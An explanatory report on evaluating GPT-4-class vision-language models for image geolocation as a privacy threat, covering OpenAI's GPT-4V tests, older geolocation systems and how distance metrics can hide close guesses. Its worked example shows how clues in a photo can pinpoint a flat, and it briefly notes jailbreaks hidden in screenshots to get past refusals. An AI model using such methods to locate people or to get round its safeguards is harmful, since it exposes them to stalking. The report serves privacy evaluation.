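# Testing GPT-4-class models for privacy-invasive capabilities: locating photographs, measuring precision and deciding on release

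## Dangerous-capability tests, image geolocation and GPT-4-class models

Image geolocation is the task of working out where a photograph was taken from what it shows, without the coordinates that a phone may store in the file. For example, a photograph posted online without coordinates might show a street from the window of a flat five or six floors up, with a bakery, parked cars, a row of coconut palms and tower blocks behind. The sign over the bakery reads "padaria", which is Portuguese, so Portugal and Brazil are the most likely countries. The line down the middle of the road is yellow, which makes Brazil the better guess, because Brazil paints the line between opposing lanes yellow and Portugal paints it white. The palms make the cool south of the country unlikely, and the towers suggest a large city. A telephone number on the awning begins with 81, the area code for Recife and its surroundings.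 Anyone can usually find the bakery's address by looking up its name. The address and the angle of the view then show which building across the street the photograph was taken from, and roughly which floor.

Most of these clues are weak on their own but strong in combination. Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016) listed much the same ones in *PlaNet*: vegetation, road markings, architecture, the language of street signs and the side of the road on which cars drive. They also noted that many photographs contain nothing useful. A photograph of a croissant could have been taken anywhere, but if the same album includes a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the croissant was probably in Paris. When they extended their system to whole albums, it did 50 per cent better than on single images.

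A patient person with a search engine can do all of this, and vision-language models increasingly can too. These AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, take images and text as input and answer in text. *Nowhere to Hide*, a February 2026 report by the campaign group Privacy International, warns that most people do not know that widely available AI tools can locate their photographs even without GPS data. The immediate risks it lists include covert surveillance, doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them), discriminatory policing and profiling. It also says the ability may help investigative journalists and people who develop robots.

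Location is one of several things a model may infer about people who never offered the information. A model may also identify someone from their face or voice, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* includes speaker identification among the risks the company tested. It may infer traits such as age, race or income, guess where a writer lives from incidental details in a text, or conclude that a pseudonymous account and a named one belong to the same person. One such inference can help with another. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that inferred local income, race, education and voting patterns from street photographs, so a person's location can hint at their traits.

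### Can it, will it, and does harm follow?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has an ability that would cause serious harm if misused, whatever the model does by default. The usual reference is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), a group of researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They separate what a model can do from its propensity to do it, and they call tests of propensity "alignment evaluations". These include checking whether the model resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous abilities.

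Testers can easily confuse what a model can do with what it will do. In the case of the photograph of the flat, the model can locate it if a competent tester who tries everything gets it to name the street. Whether it will do so depends on how it responds when a stranger types "where does she live?" into the ordinary product. A model trained to refuse may score zero on a location test and still have the ability, which a different wording of the request might bring out.

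So a test of what a model can do has to try hard, because a failed attempt may only reflect the set-up used. Shevlane and colleagues recommend bringing out hidden abilities through better prompts or extra training. They note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason in steps made it much better. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) makes the general point that a model with internet access is more capable, including at causing harm, and needs different and probably stricter tests. In the Recife example, a model with a search tool only has to read the bakery's sign and look up the address, whereas a model without one must already have learned the address.

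Answering either question doesn't establish whether harm follows. Shevlane and colleagues list "factors beyond the AI system" first among the things model evaluation can miss. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, similarly argue that geolocation risk depends on the society in which people build, use and regulate a model, as well as on the model's capabilities. A photographer's correct address is dangerous in the hands of a former partner she has moved away from, but it is useless to a friend who already has it and adds little if she has published it elsewhere. A wrong address can also harm whoever lives there, which accuracy scores don't measure.

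Geolocation fits this framework imperfectly. Shevlane and colleagues wrote about harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Their table of nine dangerous capabilities, which they call non-exhaustive, includes cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), but not locating or identifying people. Later work has mostly kept that focus. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a computer through its command line, describes dangerous-capability evaluations as central to understanding catastrophic risk. It cites tests of Google's Gemini models that cover five domains, none of them privacy.

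Shevlane and colleagues use "extreme risk" to mean harm that is very large "even relative to the scale of deployment". A stalker who finds someone's flat does that person serious harm, but this is not an extreme risk in their sense, and it is doubtful that many such cases would add up to one. Their method still works reasonably well for geolocation: evaluators assume that somebody wants to misuse the model and find out the most it can do for that person. They also recommend that developers put very strong controls on any model capable enough to cause extreme harm. That rule does not automatically extend to geolocation, so anyone who wants comparable controls there needs a separate argument.

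### Image geolocation before general models

Computer scientists had worked on the problem for fifteen years before chatbots could attempt it. *IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008), from Carnegie Mellon University, was the first modern attempt to cover the whole planet. Its program compared a new photograph with about 6.5 million photographs with known locations from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using six summary measures of overall appearance, and returned the location of the closest match. It did not identify anything in the picture. Given the view from the flat, it would have matched it to other pictures with towers and palms in a similar arrangement, and the word on the bakery's sign would have had almost no effect on the result.

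According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon System Estimates Geographic Location of Photos* (2008), the program found the Sydney Opera House similar to a hotel in Mississippi and a bridge in London, and it matched the Eiffel Tower at dusk with the Statue of Liberty at dusk as well as with other pictures of the Eiffel Tower. It still placed 16 per cent of just over 200 test photographs within 200 km of their true locations, which the university put at up to 30 times better than chance.

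In 2016, Weyand and colleagues, most of them at Google, replaced matching with classification. They divided the map into 26,263 cells, splitting cells until none held more than 10,000 of their photographs and dropping any with fewer than 50, so cities got small cells and the open ocean got none. They trained a neural network, PlaNet, on 91 million photographs to give every cell a probability. When PlaNet was uncertain, it could divide the probability among several places, as it did between Norway and New Zealand for a picture of a fjord. Its guess was the centre of the most likely cell, so the size of the cells limited its precision. On 2.3 million Flickr photographs, most of which offered few clues or none, it correctly located 3.6 per cent to street level and 10.1 per cent to city level.

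PIGEON, from a group at Stanford, combined the two approaches. Haas and colleagues started from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, and trained it further on captions they had generated about region, climate and which side of the road people drive on. They drew their cells along administrative borders, because signs and road markings tend to change there. During training they also gave partial credit for near misses. If a cell's centre lies *d* kilometres farther from the true spot than the correct cell's centre does, its target value is exp(−*d*/75), which is about 0.37 at 75 km and 0.02 at 300 km. This teaches the network which cells are neighbours, information that earlier classifiers were not given.

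After PIGEON picks the most likely cells, it compares the photograph with photographs of known location in those cells, much as IM2GPS did with photographs from around the world. This step raised the share of guesses within 1 km of the true location from 1.3 to 4.8 per cent.

Haas and colleagues trained their system on material from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene. On 5,000 locations kept out of training, it named the right country 92 per cent of the time and came within 25 km in 40.4 per cent of cases, but within 1 km in only 5.4 per cent. It won all six games against one of the world's leading professional players, even though it usually failed to find the street, which Haas and colleagues called a major limitation of the technology. They still withheld the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, because of possible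 misuse.

### What changed when a chatbot could do it

In the same year OpenAI gave its GPT-4 model the ability to take images as input. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which reports the company's tests and safeguards for this version, describes the same general training as for GPT-4. The model first learned to predict the next word in a large body of text and images, and its answers were then adjusted to human preferences. OpenAI treated success at geolocation as a sign of the model's world knowledge. Grainge and colleagues likewise describe vision-language models as locating photographs without task-specific training. This is hard to verify for models like OpenAI's because the companies do not disclose their training data, but the ability can be explained without assuming that they trained for it specifically. A model that can read Portuguese and has been trained on a lot of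 text about Brazilian cities has most of what it needs to locate the photograph of the flat.

Researchers have kept using the 237 test photographs from IM2GPS, which allows a rough comparison of old and new systems. A later, improved version of IM2GPS placed 2.5 per cent of them within 1 km, and PlaNet placed 8.4 per cent. PIGEOTTO, the sister model that Haas and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs, reached 14.8 per cent, and GeoDecoder, the best specialised system in their comparison, reached 22.1 per cent. Grainge and colleagues gave the same photographs to 25 general models with a prompt asking for country, city, neighbourhood and exact location. GPT-4 Turbo placed 21.9 per cent within 1 km and GPT-4o placed 20.7 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo, a general model, thus roughly matched GeoDecoder at street level, with a gap of less than one photograph. The comparison may overstate the newer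 models' ability, because the photographs have been available to researchers since 2008 and could be in the training data.

Wider access to geolocation probably mattered more than accuracy. Running PlaNet or PIGEON took technical skill and, in PIGEON's case, weights that its makers declined to release. A chatbot user can upload a photograph, ask about it in plain words, ask what the guess is based on, add a detail ("she said she could walk to the beach") and ask again.

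The developer's position also changed. Haas and colleagues built a geolocation system on purpose and could decline to release it. OpenAI was releasing a general assistant, and geolocation came with abilities that people want, such as reading signs aloud to blind users. It is hard to see how a developer could remove the knowledge behind geolocation and leave those abilities intact. The developer can still test how well the model geolocates photographs, train it to decline some requests, restrict who may use it, or hold back the whole product.

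### GPT-4-class models and their successors

"GPT-4-class" means general-purpose models about as capable as GPT-4, GPT-4V or GPT-4o, the generation of 2023 and 2024, which also includes GPT-4 Turbo. The term excludes the later GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and the o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6 models, which are referred to by name.

OpenAI has been withdrawing its GPT-4-class models, which newer models have overtaken. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although business and education customers kept it in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the first version of GPT-4o to shut down on 23 October 2026 in the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the models. OpenAI later set 14 January 2027 as the API shutdown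 date for the remaining general-purpose versions of GPT-4o.

The privacy question will remain after GPT-4-class models are replaced. OpenAI recommends a GPT-6 model as the replacement for GPT-4o, so an app that uses GPT-4o to caption holiday photographs will probably switch to a stronger model, even if nobody asked for better geolocation. A test showing that GPT-4o could locate a certain kind of photograph is decent evidence that its successors can too, but a GPT-4-class model's failure is much weaker evidence that later models will fail. OpenAI's 2023 judgement that GPT-4V mostly got no further than the city is evidence of this weaker kind. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to test again whenever more training or access to new tools could raise the risk, and a GPT-6 model with a search tool has had both.

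## What OpenAI tested before it released GPT-4V

Six months before it released GPT-4V, OpenAI warned that people might use GPT-4 to identify someone. The warning is in the *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023, which covers the text version of the model and explicitly excludes images. Its privacy section gives one example. GPT-4 could match a Rutgers University email address to a phone number with a New Jersey area code, and explain that it had matched them because the university is in New Jersey. It did this in a single answer, without browsing the internet, and "with high recall", meaning that it found most of the correct matches. OpenAI gave no figure for recall.

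The location of a university and the region of an area code are public facts, and the model only had to connect them. The bakery's awning in Recife is the same kind of clue. OpenAI concluded that someone could try to identify private individuals with GPT-4 "when augmented with outside data", such as a leaked customer list that the user pastes into the chat. The company trained the model to reject such requests, removed personal information from the training data where it could, built automated tests, monitored users' attempts and restricted this use in its terms. It described GPT-4's safeguards in general as limited and, in some cases, brittle.

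The same document describes a chemistry test in which GPT-4 was given tools. An outside expert whom OpenAI had asked to look for dangerous uses connected the model to a literature search, a molecule database, a web search, a synthesis planner and a program that checks whether a compound is for sale. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the expert used these tools to find alternative chemicals that could be bought. OpenAI gave this as one reason to test powerful AI systems in context, since people use them with other tools and other people. It did not report any such test for geolocation later that year.

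### Early access

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and began giving outsiders access in March 2023. One early partner was Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision. A new tool, Be My AI, used GPT-4V to describe photographs from users' phones. OpenAI reported that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it between March and early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who asked for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Be My Eyes had 500,000 blind and low-vision users who might eventually use the tool.

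Testers complained that the model made basic errors with misleading confidence. One said it had told them "very confidently" about a dish that was not on the menu. Testers also repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and those of people they met or saw in social media posts. A sighted person gets this information by looking around or into a mirror. OpenAI and Be My Eyes decided to work towards describing faces without naming anyone, and said they hoped to let blind users identify people some day. None of the pilot feedback that OpenAI reported concerns location.

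More than a thousand other early users, whom OpenAI calls alpha testers, tried the model over three months. The company sampled their traffic from July and August to see how they used GPT-4V to identify people, get medical advice and break CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A fifth of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description of an image, and OpenAI gave "what", "where" and "who is this?" as examples. OpenAI looked more closely at these prompts and found "several privacy-related concerns", which may have included location, but it did not name them or count the "where" questions. A count that separated users' own holiday pictures from pictures of other people's homes would have been useful.

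### Tests on images of people

OpenAI's quantitative tests measured refusal rate and accuracy. The refusal rate is the share of answers in which the model declines a risky request. OpenAI defined accuracy as how often the model picks the right answer from five options. Random guessing would score about 20 per cent, and the test's difficulty depends heavily on the four wrong options.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V could identify people in photographs. It used photographs of celebrities and members of the US Congress from public datasets, and photographs of employees for private and "semi-private" people. OpenAI reported that it could get the model to refuse these requests more than 98 per cent of the time and reduce its accuracy to 0 per cent.

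The zero accuracy score adds very little to the refusal rate. A model that refuses 98 per cent of requests and guesses blindly among five options on the other 2 per cent will be right 0.4 per cent of the time, which rounds to zero. Both figures therefore measure refusal and give little indication of how many of these people the model could recognise. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* describes the image version of ChatGPT as able to recognise specific people's faces, so the refusals were suppressing an ability the model had.

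OpenAI did examine the ability itself, in an appendix chart that covers two tasks. One is naming prominent celebrities and politicians from a single picture, and the other is picking a person out of one or more pictures using a reference photograph. The matching task probably matters more for private people, because the model need not have learned the face in training. The user only needs a photograph of the person, which anyone who follows her on social media has. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse matching requests too, including when a user uploads two pictures and asks whether they show the same person.

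Employees are a convenient but imperfect stand-in for private individuals. People who work at a well-known AI company may well have more pictures online with their names attached than most people do. The model may also never have learned some of these faces, in which case it would have failed to name them even without steering. For them, the refusal rate is more informative.

The company also tested how well the model judged gender, race and age from a face, mainly to check for differences between groups. It found similar performance across groups but still added refusals for most such requests. It also gave the model extra training to refuse requests for what it called ungrounded inferences, conclusions that the image and text do not support, such as an answer to "what job does she have?" about a stranger. After this training, the model refused all such requests in OpenAI's internal tests,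 although only half of the refusals were as concise as the company wanted.

These refusal rates come from OpenAI's own test prompts, and a determined user would try others. OpenAI also tested whether users could get past the refusals by putting a jailbreak (text written to make a model ignore its safety training) in a screenshot. With an added refusal system, GPT-4V met the company's internal target of refusing every disallowed request in a set of screenshots. OpenAI did not report whether anyone had used similar methods to get the model to identify a person from their face.

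### The geolocation test

OpenAI listed three privacy tests in the GPT-4V card. Two concerned identifying people, with one testing refusals and the other accuracy. The card describes the third, "Geolocalization evaluations", in a few sentences that also cover the CAPTCHA test.

OpenAI used public datasets to measure "broad geolocation", such as naming the city. It noted that this ability helps users who are looking for an item or a place, but could also reveal the location of people who want to keep it private. It said the model's abilities "generally do not go deeper than the level of identifying a city", which made it less likely that someone could find a person's precise location "via the model alone".

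OpenAI did not report a score to support this statement. It also did not report how many photographs it used, how it worded the question, how far the guesses were from the true locations, or whether the model had several attempts or any tools. It gave no refusal rate for location requests. Without a score, "in most cases" could mean that the model identified a location more precisely than the city for one photograph in a hundred or for forty in a hundred.

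It is also unclear whether the test used the five-option format. If it did, the options would have determined how hard the test was and how precise an answer it could record. Choosing Recife over Oslo, Nairobi, Tokyo and Denver takes much less knowledge than choosing it over four other cities on the same stretch of Brazilian coast. And if every option were a city, a model that recognised the street would get the same mark as one that recognised only the city.

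OpenAI cited two datasets, but neither is well suited to testing whether a model can name a city. One contains about 50,000 images from the game GeoGuessr. *Geo Image Geolocalization with Directed Feature Identification*, a University of Washington student poster by Gong and Brumley, describes what appears to be the same collection. Its Google Street View images are spread very unevenly across 124 countries, and Gong and Brumley used each image with its country's name. If the country is the only label, the dataset can't show whether the model has named the right city.

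The other dataset could support a much finer test. *VIGOR* (Zhu, Yang and Chen, 2020) contains 238,696 Street View panoramas from central parts of Manhattan, San Francisco, Chicago and Seattle, typically about 30 metres apart, and 90,618 aerial images of the same areas. The task is to match each panorama to the aerial image of the same spot. Each aerial image covers a square about 73 metres wide at the stated resolution. Zhu and colleagues also supplied GPS coordinates for the panoramas so that researchers could measure errors in metres. The dataset is a weak test of naming the city because there are only four possible answers, all of them famous.

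The results on VIGOR also suggest how much location information a street scene can hold. One method that Zhu and colleagues used as a baseline picked the right aerial image as its first choice for 33.9 per cent of panoramas in cities it had trained on, and 8.2 per cent in cities it had not. These figures don't predict how GPT-4V would do on somebody's snapshot, because the older method was given a full panorama and the direction of north, and it chose from a set of aerial images that included the right one. But when a model names only "Chicago", the picture may still contain clues to a more precise location.

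OpenAI could have asked GPT-4V for coordinates and compared them with the GPS data. It may have done so, but it published no such result. Later in 2023, *On the Promises and Challenges of Multimodal Foundation Models* reported a test of this kind, in which researchers asked GPT-4V for a postcode and coordinates as well as a city.

### Faces and places

OpenAI described no safeguards for GPT-4V that were specific to location. Its section on mitigations lists refusals of requests about identity, sensitive traits and ungrounded inferences, for some prompts that contain images of people. The outside experts had tested for ungrounded inferences about "people and places", but the refusals that followed covered requests relating to people, and there are no people in the photograph from the flat in Recife.

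Some general protections might still have caught a location request. GPT-4V refused disallowed text as reliably as GPT-4 did, so it would probably have refused a user who wrote that he wanted to find his former partner and hurt her. But the question "Where is this?" contains nothing that would trigger that kind of safeguard.

OpenAI thus restricted what the model would do with faces but largely left alone its ability to identify places. The launch announcement, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak*, also mentioned technical measures to limit what ChatGPT could conclude about people. Deccan Herald reported that Microsoft, which offered image analysis in its Bing chatbot, blurred faces too. OpenAI's closing questions for future work in the GPT-4V card include whether a model should identify public figures from their images and whether it should infer race or emotion, but not whether it should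 say where somebody lives.

OpenAI said it was cautious about faces because of privacy, the laws that apply to facial analysis and the risk of biased output. It did not explain why it treated places differently, but requests about places may be harder to judge. A request to name a stranger is fairly easy to recognise, because the picture shows a face and the user asks who it is, whereas a tourist and a stalker may ask about a street in the same words. A rule that stops the stalker would also annoy many tourists. Still, OpenAI was willing to refuse requests about faces even though the blind testers had made clear that those refusals had drawbacks too.

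OpenAI can train its next model to refuse to name faces and measure the refusal rate again. But if privacy depends on GPT-4V being unable to find the street where a photograph was taken, that protection may be lost when a new model replaces it.

### The city-level argument

OpenAI's reassurance takes up one sentence. As a case for releasing the model without a specific safeguard on location, it needs three premises:

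1. The model mostly gets no finer than the city.
2. A city is too coarse to find someone.
3. The user has only the model.

Therefore, a user is unlikely to find someone's precise location.

OpenAI explicitly asserted only the first of these premises, and its own conclusion was weaker. It wrote that the model's limits reduced the likelihood of finding someone "via the model alone". People who upload photographs to ChatGPT also have other resources, so anyone who relies on that sentence to judge the risk of release has to assume that those resources add little. If one of the premises is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, although a precise location might still be hard to find for another reason, such as a lack of useful clues in the photograph.

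Measured distances between the model's guesses and the true locations would be the best evidence against the claim that it can identify only the city. Testers would need photographs with known coordinates, a prompt that asks for the most precise location the model can give, and a count of how many guesses fall within a set distance, such as a kilometre. If a large share did, the claim would be false. Even a small share could be a problem. If the model found the right street for one photograph in twenty, it would still get no finer than the city in most cases, but a stalker with forty photographs of a woman's neighbourhood could expect two correct streets. He would not know which two unless the answers agreed with each other or he could check them. An average can also hide a high success rate on the photographs that matter most, such as views of residential streets.

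To test whether a city is too coarse, researchers would have to study searches for people. They could give volunteers a photograph and facts that an acquaintance might already know, such as a first name and an occupation, and tell only half of them the city. If the volunteers who knew the city found the right address much more often, or much faster, that would be evidence against the premise. Court records of people who started with a city and found an address would also be relevant evidence. Speed matters by OpenAI's own standard, because in the March card's discussion of weapons the company wrote that a key driver of risk was GPT-4's ability to shorten research on public but hard-to-find information. Results would also depend on the size of the place, which could be a large city like Recife or a town with one school.

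Nearly anyone who can open ChatGPT can also open a map and a search engine, so the assumption that the user has only the model is false if taken literally. To find out how much difference these tools make, testers could compare the model alone with the same model connected to web search and maps, and with a person who uses all of them together. If the combinations did no better than the model alone, OpenAI would have been right to leave them out. If they regularly narrowed a location from a city to an address, a test of the model alone would be a poor measure of the risk to the person in the photograph. OpenAI had good reason to run this comparison before release, because its warning in March was about GPT-4 combined with outside data.

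## Measuring how close a guess is

To find out whether a model can locate a photograph more precisely than the city, testers measure how far each guess is from the true location, then summarise these distances in one or two figures. The most familiar summaries can hide the few very close guesses that matter most for privacy.

### From an answer to a distance

A model may answer only "Recife" when asked where the photograph from the flat was taken. To measure the error, a tester looks up the name with a geocoder, a service that converts place names into coordinates. It usually returns a point near the middle of the area. Suppose the flat is at latitude −8.12 and longitude −34.90, and the geocoder puts Recife at −8.05, −34.88. The answer is correct but counts as an error of about 8 km, mostly because of the size of the city. The geocoder can also place a common name such as Santa Cruz in the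 wrong country.

Testers can avoid the lookup by asking for coordinates. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked for a country, city, latitude and longitude in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*. GeoBench, a test described by the research organisation Epoch AI, requires coordinates and a country in a fixed format. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents look and move around in Street View scenes, and a program takes the first valid pair of coordinates from each agent's final reply.

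A model can identify the right place and still give the wrong coordinates. A tenth of a degree of latitude is about 11 km, so rounding to one decimal place can put the answer more than 5 km out. Dropping the minus sign from the latitude would put the flat 1,800 km too far north, in the Atlantic. Asking for the place name as well helps catch these errors, because any answer in which the name and coordinates disagree can then be checked.

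Some tests only compare names. Mao and colleagues also set 80 questions that ask for a street, city, state or country. Their program ignores capitals and punctuation and accepts listed variants such as "Czechia" and "Czech Republic", but otherwise requires an exact match. It marks "Kenya or Uganda" wrong even when the place is in Kenya, so a model can't gain credit by listing candidates. Name matching can also reject a close guess if it falls across a boundary. One image used by Jay and colleagues comes from Badalona, which adjoins Barcelona. A model that answered "Barcelona" would name the wrong city, although the centre of Barcelona is only about 9 km from where the image was taken.

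Once both places have coordinates, testers usually calculate the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest path over the surface of a sphere. For latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, it is:

*d* = 2*r* · arcsin √[ sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) ]

Here *r* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. The first term under the root covers the north–south separation and the second the east–west separation. The cosines make the second term smaller farther from the equator, because lines of longitude converge towards the poles. In the Recife example, the 0.07 degrees of latitude come to 7.8 km and the 0.02 degrees of longitude to 2.2 km, which combine to give a distance of 8.1 km.

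The Earth is slightly flattened, so Mao and colleagues measured distances on an ellipsoid rather than a sphere. They report that the two methods differ by less than 0.6 per cent. A mistake in the formula would matter much more. Jay and colleagues printed the formula without the factor of 2, which would halve every distance if their code had the same error.

### The customary thresholds

Threshold accuracy is the share of photographs that a model places within a set distance of where they were taken. Haas and colleagues followed earlier researchers in using five distances, each with a rough everyday name. The names are convenient but can mislead, because the distances are measured without regard to boundaries.

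| Threshold | Customary name | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | Street | A hit may be the right building or a street twelve minutes' walk away. |
| 25 km | City | A hit may be in the wrong town, and an exact address counts the same as the city centre. |
| 200 km | Region | For a photograph of Recife, João Pessoa is a hit, although it is the capital of the next state. |
| 750 km | Country | For a photograph of Paris, Brussels is a hit. For one of Recife, São Paulo is a miss, although it is in the right country. |
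| 2,500 km | Continent | For a photograph of Madrid, Casablanca is a hit. |

OpenAI's claim about GPT-4V concerns the first two rows and can't be tested with a score at 25 km. The 1 km score is more informative but still coarse. A circle with that radius covers 3.1 square kilometres, which would hold about 31,000 people in a district with 10,000 residents per square kilometre, or perhaps one farmhouse in open country. A test of whether a model can find an address should add a finer threshold, such as 100 metres, if the true coordinates are accurate enough.

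### Ten photographs

Suppose a model locates ten photographs with errors of 0.3, 0.8, 4, 12, 40, 90, 180, 600, 1,500 and 8,000 km. These figures are invented, but the pattern of several good guesses and a few enormous misses is typical. The mean error is 1,043 km, of which the worst guess contributes 800 km. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth errors, is 65 km. Either figure on its own can understate the threat to privacy, because the model placed two of the ten photographs, or 20 per cent, within 1 km.

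OpenAI says that GPT-4V generally can't locate a photograph more precisely than the city. The same would be true of this imaginary model, because eight of its ten guesses miss by more than a kilometre.

If the two closest guesses had instead been 15 and 20 km out, the mean would rise only from 1,043 to 1,046 km, the median would stay at 65 km, and the share within 25 km would stay at 40 per cent. But the share within 1 km would fall from 20 per cent to zero. By contrast, cutting the worst error from 8,000 to 800 km would lower the mean to 323 km without making anyone easier to find.

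Real results show the same effect. Haas and colleagues found that PIGEON's last step, which compares a photograph with others of known location, more than tripled the share of guesses within 1 km. But it cut the median error only from 50 to 45 km, and the mean error rose slightly, from 252 to 255 km. A reader who saw only the mean would conclude that the step did not help.

The choice of summary statistic can also change which model ranks higher. Jay and colleagues tested a range of models on 1,602 Street View images. Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B had a mean error of 752 km and a median of 305 km, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on both, at 1,450 km and 382 km. But Claude named the right city for 10.2 per cent of the images and Gemini for only 7.9 per cent. The mean was far above the median even for OpenAI's o1, which had the lowest mean error, at 681 km against a median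 of 183 km. Jay and colleagues attribute such gaps between mean and median to outliers in which the model is completely wrong.

Mean and median error are reasonable measures of a model's general knowledge of geography. Privacy risk depends much more on the share of very close guesses, so a privacy test should report that share.

### Scores that combine all the distances

Many tests report points from the game GeoGuessr instead. The company doesn't publish its rule, but Haas and colleagues reconstructed it for the world map as approximately

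score = 5000 · exp(−*d*/1492.7)

with *d* in kilometres. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score halves with roughly every 1,034 km of error. An error of 0.5 km therefore scores about 4,998 and an error of 5 km about 4,983. That difference of 15 points is no larger than the difference between missing by 2,000 km and missing by 2,017 km. Yet the searcher with the 0.5 km error has 0.8 square kilometres to search, and the one with the 5 km error has 79.

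The rule suits a game, where recognising the country should earn a decent reward, but the score barely changes over the distances that matter for privacy. The ten invented errors average 3,915 points, and moving the two closest guesses out to 15 and 20 km lowers that average by only 11.

Mao and colleagues use almost the same constant, a tenth of the diagonal of the smallest rectangle of latitude and longitude that contains the map. The score would therefore fall faster with distance on a map of one country, and scores from different maps are not comparable. They average scores instead of distances so that a few intercontinental misses don't dominate the result and a missing answer can count as zero. They also convert each average back into the distance that would produce that score. They warn that this "score-equivalent distance" is not the mean error. For the ten photographs, the score-equivalent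 distance is about 365 km, while the mean error is 1,043 km.

Investigators at Bellingcat, who locate photographs and videos as part of their reporting, wanted a measure that rewards accuracy over the final few kilometres. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) keeps the GeoGuessr score for judging whether a model finds the general area and adds a Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 for a completely inaccurate model to 100 for a perfect one. The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold reduction in error counts the same, whether from 500 to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 metres.

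The geometric mean is simpler than Bellingcat's score and shows how much difference logarithms make. A tester averages the logarithms of the errors and converts the result back into kilometres. For the ten photographs, this gives 47 km. If the two closest guesses are instead off by 15 and 20 km, the geometric mean rises to 96 km, while the ordinary mean barely changes.

A logarithmic score still mixes different kinds of improvement. Cutting an error from 8,000 to 800 km improves the score as much as cutting one from 800 to 80 metres, but only the second could help somebody find a person's home. A model could therefore improve its score considerably by confusing continents less often. Postma and Ramalho also published how many photographs each model placed within various distance bands, and those counts are more directly relevant to the risk to the people in the pictures.

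### Refusals and missing answers

When a model declines to answer, there is no distance to measure. If testers leave those cases out, a model can improve its average by skipping the hard photographs. If the imaginary model had declined its three worst photographs, its mean error would have dropped from 1,043 to 47 km and its median from 65 to 12 km. Its share within 1 km would have risen to 29 per cent of the photographs it answered but stayed at 20 per cent of all ten.

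Mao and colleagues score every missing answer as zero. They gave each agent 40 steps for looking and moving around, and accepted "I do not know" as an answer, although any guess scores more than zero under their rule. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of steps on 62 of 80 places that the researchers had chosen themselves. It averaged 4,999 points on the 18 places where it answered, but 1,125 over all 80, which looks like the score of a model that usually misses by more than 2,000 km.

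The second average is so high that at most four of those 18 guesses can have been more than a kilometre out. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore placed at least 14 of the 80 locations, or 17.5 per cent, within 1 km, despite an overall score near the bottom of the table. A tester who took that score of 1,125 points as a measure of ability would badly underestimate the model. The average over answered places can instead overstate ability. As Mao and colleagues point out, each model answers a different set of places, and a model may well answer only when the clues are good.

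Testers can avoid both mistakes by reporting the share of all photographs for which the model gave a close answer, a poor answer or no answer. They should also separate the reasons for missing answers. Postma and Ramalho reported that, out of 52 photographs, the commercial service GeoSeer refused four, a Mistral model refused one, one of the Kimi models failed to give coordinates for one, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on one. A time-out is a fault in the set-up that more time may fix, whereas a refusal may come from training or a safety filter.

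### How many photographs are enough

Small tests give an imprecise estimate of the share of photographs placed within 1 km, because fairly few guesses are that close. Several models in Bellingcat's test placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs within a kilometre. Ten of 52 is 19 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for chance in which photographs were sampled, runs from about 11 to 32 per cent.

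Large samples reduce this uncertainty. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* charts results for 6,000 photographs, with 95 per cent intervals on the median errors. With that many photographs, a measured share of 24 per cent would be accurate to within about one percentage point. That margin covers only random sampling error. If all 6,000 were holiday pictures of famous squares, we could infer very little from the figure about how well the model locates views from bedroom windows.

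Very small tests are especially weak evidence that a model can't do something. Epoch AI reports that most models on one GeoBench map answered 100 images, but some of the more expensive ones answered as few as 20. If a model placed none of 20 photographs within a kilometre, its true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. Mao and colleagues' test has only 11 street-name questions. The best model got five right, which is compatible with a true rate of about 21 to 72 per cent.

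Averages need error margins as well. Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7, the two best agents on Mao and colleagues' set of championship rounds, averaged 4,352 and 4,306 points. The standard errors were 128 and 146, so the order of the two agents could easily be due to chance.

### Confidence and reasons

Someone using a model to find a stranger would also want to know which of its guesses to believe. If the imaginary model gave high confidence to its two closest guesses and low confidence to the rest, its answers would be much more useful to a stalker than one would expect from the 20 per cent figure.

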